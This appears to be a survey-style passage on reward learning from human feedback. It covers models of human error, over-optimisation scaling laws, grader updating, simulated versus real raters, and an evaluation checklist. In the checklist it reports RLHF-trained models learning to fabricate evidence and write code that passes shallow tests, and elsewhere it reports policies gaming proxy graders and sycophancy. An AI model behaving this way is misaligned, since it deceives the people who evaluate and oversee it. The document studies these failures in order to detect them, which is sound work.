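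The contractors mislabelled 5–10% of pairs. To see how much this mattered, the researchers added random errors to the program's labels. Errors at that rate badly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge but had little effect in most games, so random mistakes don't explain the poor results in Breakout and Pong. In those two games, the contractors had cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. An agent could sometimes do well by their standard if it missed the ball and took an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they had also penalized deaths, which the score ignores, and the agent became passive.

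A fitted β can make up for some systematic errors because it makes the robot rely less on the person's feedback. Ghosal and colleagues simulated short-sighted people, people who cared only about the most intense moment of an experience, and people who overestimated or underestimated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations for the first two groups but not for the third. Knowing the exact bias often worked much better than fitting β.

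A close fit to the person's behaviour doesn't prove that the inferred reward is right, either. When simulated people were extremely short-sighted, the formula described their behaviour well, but about equally well under many different rewards. The fourth step of the procedure therefore checks the inferred reward itself.

### How wrong can the model of the person be?

Models of human behaviour are never perfect, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that in the worst case a small error in the model causes a large error in the inferred reward. Their theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, yet the squared error of the inferred reward is more than half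 the largest possible.

Suppose the demonstrations include a steering angle of exactly 12.3 degrees. The constructed person follows the model, except that under one unlikely reward they very strongly prefer angles extremely close to 12.3. This range is so narrow that the preference hardly changes their overall behaviour. The 12.3-degree angle is strong evidence for the unlikely reward, but the robot misses this because it doesn't know about the preference.

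Real people are unlikely to have quirks at exactly the angles someone happened to record. Hong and colleagues also prove a reassuring result for people whose behaviour changes more smoothly:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between person and model

Halving the error in the model therefore halves the limit on the error in the reward. The number c measures how sharply an action's probability peaks as the reward changes. The proof assumes that the demonstrations point to a single best reward, and that once an action starts to become less likely as the reward shifts, it doesn't become more likely again. The paper gives a simple navigation task in which the second assumption fails.

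In experiments, small errors in the model of the person never caused a sudden large error in the inferred reward. The tests used simulated biases in grid worlds and in the game Lunar Lander, where the robot had to infer where the person wanted to land. Ten real people also played Lunar Lander, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate these players and treated it as the true person, then tried models ranging from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation itself. The inferred landing site became more accurate as the model approached the imitation. But all these models fell between near-perfect play and the imitation, and a real designer's model could be wrong in some other way.

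A model of human error that is more than slightly wrong can be worse than no model. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with a range of biases and inferred their rewards using the usual formula with a β of 10. The results could be so poor that the robot would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its prior beliefs. In many cases, a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than the usual formula.

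They also found that a bias can make behaviour more informative if the robot models the bias correctly. In one simulation, a driver had one of four sets of preferences, so identifying the right one took 2 bits. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferences, so watching this driver gave almost no information (0.006 bits). A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged otherwise, so watching this driver gave 1.0 bit. Random errors can help too, because the consistency of people's choices shows how strong their preferences are.

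The gain depends on knowing the bias precisely, and Chan and colleagues tested only simulated people. In later work on fitting β, Ghosal and colleagues found that with short-sighted simulated people, a default β of 0.5 did better than a default of 1, and 5 did worse. This suggests that some of the harm from a wrong model comes from trusting it too much, and that a designer can reduce this harm without identifying the bias.

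### Options the person never had

The robot can also be wrong about the choice set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper, fuller packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

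The researchers tested five kinds of error with simulated demonstrations in grid worlds. The table shows the average reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right choice set. A negative number means the robot without that knowledge happened to do better.

| Could the person give the best demonstration? | The robot's mistake | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
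| Yes | Added options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Added options the person didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Both | 2.06 |

The typical loss was zero in every row, and the large average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. These losses happen when the person has only bad options and picks the least bad, but the robot infers that every other option was better. In one example, the robot concluded that the person wanted a long route through lava.

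Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, because a large set usually contains something worse than what the person did. In 2021 Ananth Jonnavittula and Dylan Losey recommended the opposite. They argued that people with disabilities or poor controls often can't show what they mean, so a robot should compare a demonstration only with similar or simpler ones.

Judging by the table, which advice applies depends on whether the person could have given the best demonstration. Adding options does no harm on average if they could, but it is harmful if they couldn't, as when a chair blocks path 3. Freedman and colleagues drew most of the choice sets at random, so their averages don't show which situation is more common. A robot that sees a surprisingly poor demonstration could ask whether a better one was possible.

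### Learning the biases from data

Designers can't list every human bias, so it would help if a program could learn them. But the same behaviour can come from different combinations of wishes and mistakes. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work, or may enjoy writing late into the night. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that no amount of observed behaviour can settle such questions without further assumptions, because any reward is consistent with the behaviour under some account of how the person plans.

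Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way on similar tasks. They also assumed either that the designer knows the true reward for some of those tasks or that the person plans almost perfectly. In the version with known rewards, a neural network learned from 7,000 examples how the person turned a reward into behaviour. A program then searched for the unknown rewards on 1,000 other tasks that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour.

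The table shows how much of the best possible reward an agent earned when it planned with the inferred rewards. Of the twelve simulated people, one planned perfectly and five had systematic biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The other six were copies of these six with random errors added.

| How the program modelled the person | Without random errors | With random errors | All twelve |
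|---|---|---|---|
| As nearly perfect, with an exact planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |
| As perfect, with a network | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| As making random errors, with a network | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards, with a network | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning biases isn't yet worthwhile, because a network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm. For the person who planned perfectly, the exact planner achieved 98.1% and the learned one 86.9%. But across all twelve people, the learned model did best. The exact planner failed mainly on people who made random errors, because it treated those errors as deliberate choices. Systematic biases reduced its performance much less, probably because finding the most valuable square was enough to do well in these grids.

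The program earned about 3% or less when it had no known rewards and didn't start by assuming near-perfect planning. Fitting β applies the same idea on a much smaller scale. It also relies on known rewards, but it needs about 20 pieces of each form of feedback instead of thousands of examples. However, a single number can't describe a bias such as optimism.

### Multiplying the evidence

Once each form has its own β, combining them takes one multiplication:

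belief in a reward ∝ prior belief × P(demonstration | reward, β for demonstrations) × P(comparison | reward, β for comparisons) × …

Here ∝ means "proportional to". The forms of feedback need no further weights, because a form with a low β has nearly the same probabilities under every reward and so barely changes the robot's belief. Suppose the owner clumsily demonstrates path 3 with a joystick (β = 0.5), then carefully compares the paths and prefers path 1 (β = 1). The robot ends up assigning a probability of 0.27 to the owner wanting to protect the carpet, so the comparison outweighs the demonstration. If the robot wrongly assumed β = 2 for the demonstration, that probability would be 0.88, and the demonstration would outweigh the comparison.

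In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) use this rule to teach robots. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. The robot learns first from demonstrations, then from comparisons. To keep the calculation simple, their update for demonstrations leaves out the formula's denominator. They report that in simulation and in user studies with a robot arm, the robot learned more efficiently than with either kind of feedback alone.

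They also prove that collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as asking questions first. The robot learns the same amount from a demonstration whenever it comes, but it can choose better questions once it has seen some demonstrations. The theorem assumes that the designer will collect demonstrations in any case, so it doesn't show that they are worth the effort.

In the Atari experiments, the agent first learned to imitate an expert player. It then trained on a reward model learned from comparisons of 1.7-second clips, while a separate loss term kept pulling it towards the expert's actions. With only about 1,000 comparisons, mostly from the program, the combination beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games.

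Demonstrations helped most where an agent was unlikely to score points by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress, since none of their clips showed behavior worth preferring. In Q*bert, demonstrations plus about 1,100 comparisons beat 6,800 comparisons without demonstrations. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

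### Choosing the next question

A robot that can ask questions should look for ones whose answers it can't predict but the person can give easily. Bıyık and colleagues measure this as

information from a question = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's uncertainty about the answer

An older method considered only the robot's uncertainty about the answer. It would rate a choice between two identical paths as an ideal question, because the robot can't predict which one the person will pick, even though the answer teaches it nothing. Asking whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour is nearly as useless. Subtracting the person's own uncertainty rules out such questions. The earlier figure of 0.47 bits for comparing paths 1 and 3 is the robot's uncertainty of 1 bit minus the person's 0.53, while comparing path 2 with itself yields 1 − 1 = 0.

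The robot can also subtract a penalty for the owner's time from the information each question would yield, and stop when no question yields more than the penalty. If the owner prefers path 3 to path 1, asking again yields 0.21 bits, but after a second identical answer, asking a third time yields only 0.04. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the robot should stop after the second answer.

Researchers can use the same calculation to choose between forms of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative form when simulated people were reliable, but comparisons were better when people were unreliable, even if β was the same for both forms. Unreliable people often demonstrate something uninformative, like path 2, which a comparison can leave out. Starting with demonstrations is therefore a poor rule when people find demonstrating difficult.

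A low guess for β is safe when a robot is interpreting feedback it already has, but it can mislead a robot that is deciding what to ask for. In one simulation, people were very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A program that assumed β = 1 for every form of feedback underrated comparisons, and so asked for the wrong kind. Using the correct β to choose questions helped more than using it to interpret the answers.

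The effort each kind of feedback takes can change the choice between them again. In the three-path example, a demonstration with β = 2 yields 0.77 bits and a comparison with β = 0.5 yields 0.16 bits. If a demonstration takes a minute and a comparison takes five seconds, comparisons yield more than twice as much information per second, at least until further answers add little new information.

Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, built a method that takes account of cost. Their robots learned to avoid side effects such as breaking vases. The program groups similar situations and asks most often about the groups where its predictions have been wrong. To choose the form of feedback, it considers how informative each form has been, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to respond. It also gives a bonus to forms it has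 rarely tried. (The paper's text says that the program favours informative forms, but its printed formula divides by the measure of information, so anyone who implements it should check this step.)

In four simulated domains, robots trained this way caused about as few or fewer side effects than robots trained by other methods, but they took longer to reach the goal because they avoided damage. In a city navigation task, the average cost of reaching the goal was 49, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and 51 for one that knew about all of them in advance. No single order of requesting the forms of feedback was best in every task. With a small budget, asking for demonstrations before corrections worked better in a box-pushing task, while the reverse order worked better in the vase task.

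The method assumes that the designer knows how much time each form of feedback takes and that every answer is correct. Ghosal and colleagues model mistakes but ignore time. A practical system needs a fitted β for each form and a measured time for each kind of question.

### When combining makes things worse

Adding another kind of feedback can hurt if the learner relies on it too much. In the racing game Enduro, the expert in the Atari study averaged only 641 points. Agents trained on 6,800 comparisons reached about 1,600 without demonstrations and 1,200 with them, because the training kept pushing them to imitate the expert's mediocre driving. Gradually removing this pressure to imitate helped in Enduro but hurt in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the demonstrations were essential.

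The researchers also tried generating extra labels that always preferred the expert's clips to the agent's early attempts. This helped in the three games hardest to explore but hurt performance in Breakout, where the expert had never tunnelled behind the wall. Such labels in effect give the expert a very high β. Imitating every takeover does the same, and when the operators were clumsy, it left the humanoid robot performing worse than it had with demonstrations alone.

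Averaging the predictions of separate reward models doesn't remove the problem. In the experiment with six forms of feedback, adding corrections still lowered performance. If designers can't measure reliability beforehand, they can train several policies and choose between them during use, as in the late ensemble for edits.

Combining forms of feedback is most useful when they have different biases. Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more cautiously than they do. A car trained only on their demonstrations would drive too aggressively, and comparisons can reveal the mistake. A designer should therefore infer a reward from each form separately before multiplying the likelihoods. If the rewards disagree by more than the fitted β values can explain, at least one form probably contains a systematic error.

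Agreement between forms of feedback is weaker evidence, because the forms may share a bias. The multiplication rule assumes that errors in different pieces of feedback are independent. If the owner wrongly thinks that path 1 avoids the carpet, they will demonstrate path 1 and also prefer it to path 3, and the robot will count the same misconception twice. With β = 1, the demonstration lowers the robot's belief in the truth from 0.50 to 0.12, and the comparison lowers it to 0.02.

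Calibration can expose a shared misconception, but only if the instructions let it affect people's choices. An owner told to protect the carpet will still choose path 1 and reveal the error. If the instructions say how many points each path is worth, the owner will choose correctly and appear reliable.

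## Checking that the feedback improved the agent

After estimating the errors in human feedback and training an agent on it, a developer still has to check whether the agent improved. The developer can't use the learned reward for this, because training raises it whether or not the agent's behaviour improves.

### Where over-optimisation sets in

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the problem by using a "gold" reward model in place of people. Other reward models learned from its labels, and the researchers trained policies against those models while tracking the gold score. It rose at first and then fell, roughly along the curve

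true score = d × (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. With a = 1 and b = 0.5 (illustrative values), the score peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is about 7.4. At a divergence of about 55 it is back to zero, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training.

At any given divergence, the usual penalty for diverging from the starting point allowed a higher learned reward but no measurably higher gold score. This suggests that the penalty protects a policy only by keeping it near its starting point, which stopping early would also do. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, found that methods such as DPO over-optimise along the same curve, even though they have no separate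 reward model to exploit.

More labels move the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the true gain grows roughly in proportion to

√( the smaller of log M and K )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows. The best K is therefore about log M. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8, so the developer can allow only 50% more divergence, and the gain is only 22% larger. The reason is that M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of n random draws from a bell curve improves only with the square root of log n.

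The law closely fitted experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. But its derivation assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so knowing that one answer is good doesn't help to judge the next. Critiques and rules are useful because they carry over between answers, so the law may underestimate how much they help.

### Updating the grader during training

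Instead of stopping at the peak for good, a developer can stop there, correct the reward and carry on. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this where an expert can judge outputs well but can't judge very many. The everyday grader is a copy of the model in training, with a grading prompt. In the first version of the method, the loop is:

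1. Train for 50 steps against the weak grader.
2. Have the expert score 100 fresh outputs.
3. If the expert's scores haven't clearly fallen, go back to the first step.
4. If they have, collect new critiques of the model's current outputs, rewrite the grader's prompt to reflect them, and continue training.

The frequent checks are necessary because over-optimisation was hard to reverse once it had happened.

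The new prompt is a rubric based on ten of the expert's critiques. The researchers generated 10 or 20 candidate rubrics each time and kept the three whose scores agreed best with the expert's. Most of the expert's work was choosing between rubrics and checking for over-optimisation.

In the second version, the researchers fine-tuned graders to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. These graders were more robust, so the researchers updated them on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for scores to fall.

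In one setting, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the best first experiment for an alignment research proposal. Training directly on the order of 100,000 expert scores raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that gain each other method recovered and how many times fewer expert judgements it needed.

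| Grader | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Research plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated by prompt | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | Up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, less data | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, most data | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rewriting the grader's prompt helped with stories, mostly in the first round. With research plans, it did no better than leaving the grader unchanged and stopping training in time. Fine-tuning the grader worked in both settings, and the later critiques mattered. When the researchers retrained Qwen3-8B from the beginning, graders from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gain, but the first-round grader, trained only on critiques of the untrained model's stories, did not recover all of it.

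Ye and Benton also trained a grader on the expert's scores alone, using as much data as their largest fine-tuning run. The policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. Graders that saw the written feedback but not the scores did as well as those that saw both. This is good evidence for collecting critiques, but Ye and Benton made the comparison only on stories. The score-only grader also produced a number directly, while the others reasoned in writing first, so some of their advantage may come from the reasoning.

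The savings in human time are also smaller than they sound. The smallest fine-tuning run started with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 per round. If a critique takes ten minutes, the first 3,000 would take a person 500 hours. Each method also had only one or two training runs, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

### An expert that was a language model

Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. In each case the same model then scored the results, and no person judged them. The experiments therefore show that a small model can learn from relatively few critiques to produce work that a larger model rates well, but not that readers would prefer the stories or that researchers would run the planned experiments.

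There are reasons to doubt both. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), people and a language model rated 100 human-written and 100 AI-written stories. People found the two sets about equally creative. The model gave every AI-written story full marks for creativity, and its ratings of surprise for the human-written stories were unrelated to people's. Opus 4.1 may separate stories better, since it wrote a critique first and scored out of 100. Human taste is not a firm standard either. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a test in which three older models' judgements hardly correlated with experts', but the experts agreed only moderately with one another.

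The closest evidence for research plans is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a set of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals that experienced researchers had compared. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers preferred 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Almost all the other models were close to chance. Choosing between proposals calls for much the same judgement as criticising a plan, although the tasks are different.

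None of this refutes the finding about efficiency, which concerns passing a stronger judge's standards to a weaker one. But I suspect that finding is the wrong thing to rely on here, because language models may learn each other's standards more easily than a person's.

### Which studies used real people

Much of the recent evidence on richer feedback has the same limitation. The table sorts the main studies by who gave the feedback.

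| Form of feedback | Real people | Programs or language models |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | InstructGPT; the simulated backflip | Most labels in the Atari experiments |
| Scores, presses and marks | TAMER; COACH; marked passages; R4 on two tasks | R4 on six tasks |
| Takeovers | HIL-SERL; RECAP; ROVE; BEE | None of the main studies |
| Edits | HelpSteer3; translators' corrections; Cursor | Misra and colleagues; CIPHER; the discharge summaries |
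| Critiques | Scheurer and colleagues; the furniture grid | Song and colleagues; Klissarov and colleagues; Ye and Benton |
| Descriptions and rubrics | The mushroom task; physicians' rubrics | Machine-written rubrics, and the graders in nearly every study |
| Reactions from users | Hearts; replies in WildChat | Williams and colleagues |
| Six forms compared | None | Metz, Geiszl and colleagues |
| Estimating β | Seven people in Ghosal and colleagues' study | Most of the other experiments |

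The evidence that human feedback improved the agent is strongest for methods in which a person takes control from a robot, because real people gave the feedback and the robot either finished the task or didn't. The evidence is weakest for the newest methods for learning from critiques, since almost all the critics were language models, which often had access to the answer.

### How simulated feedback differs from human feedback

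Simulated annotators work well for some purposes. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a pool of them that cost about a fiftieth as much as crowdworkers. The pool matched the majority view of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. Ranking eleven models by simulated feedback gave nearly the same order as ranking them by human feedback.

With human labels, quality peaked and then fell as the model was over-optimised. When one GPT-4 prompt supplied all the labels, quality kept rising with more training because GPT-4 was too consistent. The researchers had to use 13 different annotators and flip a quarter of the labels at random to reproduce the fall. A developer who relied on the single annotator would have concluded that it was safe to train for much longer.

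The realistic simulation's labels could not replace human labels in training, either. People preferred the resulting model's answers to a reference model's 43% of the time, about the same as before preference training (44%). That figure was 50% for a model trained on GPT-4's consistent labels and 55% for one trained on real people's labels.

Robotics researchers also deliberately add errors to simulated feedback. *B-Pref* (2021) describes simulated teachers that choose with random noise, give more weight to the end of a clip, or flip some answers. But programmers can add only the errors they already know about. Researchers discovered praise loops and the Atari contractors' fondness for hitting the ball because real people gave the feedback. Simulated feedback can also be harder to learn from than human feedback. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023),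 one method did much worse with a program's error-free labels than with human ones.

Simulated users can make an agent look more successful than it is with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agent on the same 165 customer-service problems with 451 people and 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulated customers gave all their details at once and rarely got annoyed. People sent short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% when GPT-4o played the customer. The paper closely examined one simulator's ratings, which were higher than people's for how natural the agent seemed and for willingness to use it again.

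The choice of simulator also affects the agent's measured success rate. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model playing the customer, and the success rate moved by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated customers were also a worse guide to how the agent would do with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, a difference that an average over all users would hide.

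*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made the most direct comparison between simulated and human raters. In the study, 530 people talked to four models and ranked them, then GPT-4o repeated the experiment as each person, using that person's profile. GPT-4o's overall ranking of the four models matched the people's ranking, but it picked an individual's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time. GPT-4o also ranked the model listed first in its input as best in 45% of trials and the one listed last in 7%, while people showed only a slight preference for one position.

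When a human user became more flattering, the model tended to flatter more in its next message, but it flattered less when GPT-4o played the user. A test with simulated users could therefore miss escalating flattery that happens with real ones.

Simulated users can also respond to flattery differently from real users. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) found that in real ChatGPT conversations, users who replied disputed the answer 20.5% of the time after the model had challenged their view and 8.2% of the time after it had agreed with them. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna disputed the answer 27.1% of the time in both cases, and reacted mainly to whether the model was right. With that simulator, a model would gain little by agreeing with mistaken users, so a test might not reveal how strongly real people reward agreement. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators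 came closer to real users, so developers should check the simulator they use.

Training can improve simulators. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), trained simulators predicted people's ratings of 909 conversations better than prompted ones did. For now, simulated people are most useful for discarding weak methods cheaply. Claims about how real users will respond, or how long it is safe to train an agent, need to be tested with real users.

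### A checklist

The first two checks need planning before anyone gives feedback. The other three apply to the finished agent.

1. **Give a simpler method the same hours of human time.** If a comment takes 30 seconds and a preference label takes 5, the fair comparison for 1,000 comments is 6,000 labels. The hours should include training annotators and any work the developer throws away. Ye and Benton gave their score-only grader as many judgements as the other graders, but a person could probably have scored more stories in the time it takes to write the critiques. The gap may be modest when reading takes most of the time, as it did with marked passages.

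2. **Train a version with the feedback's content removed.** A developer could reduce each critique to "correct" or "incorrect", as Song and colleagues did, attach each comment to the wrong answer, or let a robot practise for the same number of attempts without takeovers. If this version does as well, the gain came from the extra attempts or from the model that rewrote the answers.

3. **Test without feedback present.** The test should use new tasks and count only first attempts, with no critique in the prompt and no operator ready to step in. An agent that does better only after a comment has learned to take advice, which is useful but different. If an operator has to take over during a robot's test, the attempt is a failure.

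4. **Use judges who gave no training feedback, and check their answers against the truth where possible.** The judges shouldn't know which system produced which output, and the order should vary. New judges can still share the old ones' weaknesses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people check answers about long passages in three minutes and programs in ten. After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but hardly any more were correct. On one version of the passage task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried. Judges therefore need enough time, and some tasks with known answers. If a language model does most of the judging, people should repeat a sample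 that includes both easy and hard cases.

5. **Test for flattery and for damage to other abilities.** Approval ratings can miss flattery, as they did with the GPT-4o update. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, preference training made models more sycophantic, and people gave more sycophantic models higher ratings even after adjusting for length. Besides criticising the model's correct answers, the developer can ask the same question as users with opposite opinions and see whether the answer changes. The developer should run these tests separately for the kinds of users who give the highest ratings, since a model can learn to flatter only them. For other abilities, the developer should repeat tests from before training in subjects the feedback never covered. A robot that has learned to fold shirts should still be able to do its earlier tasks.
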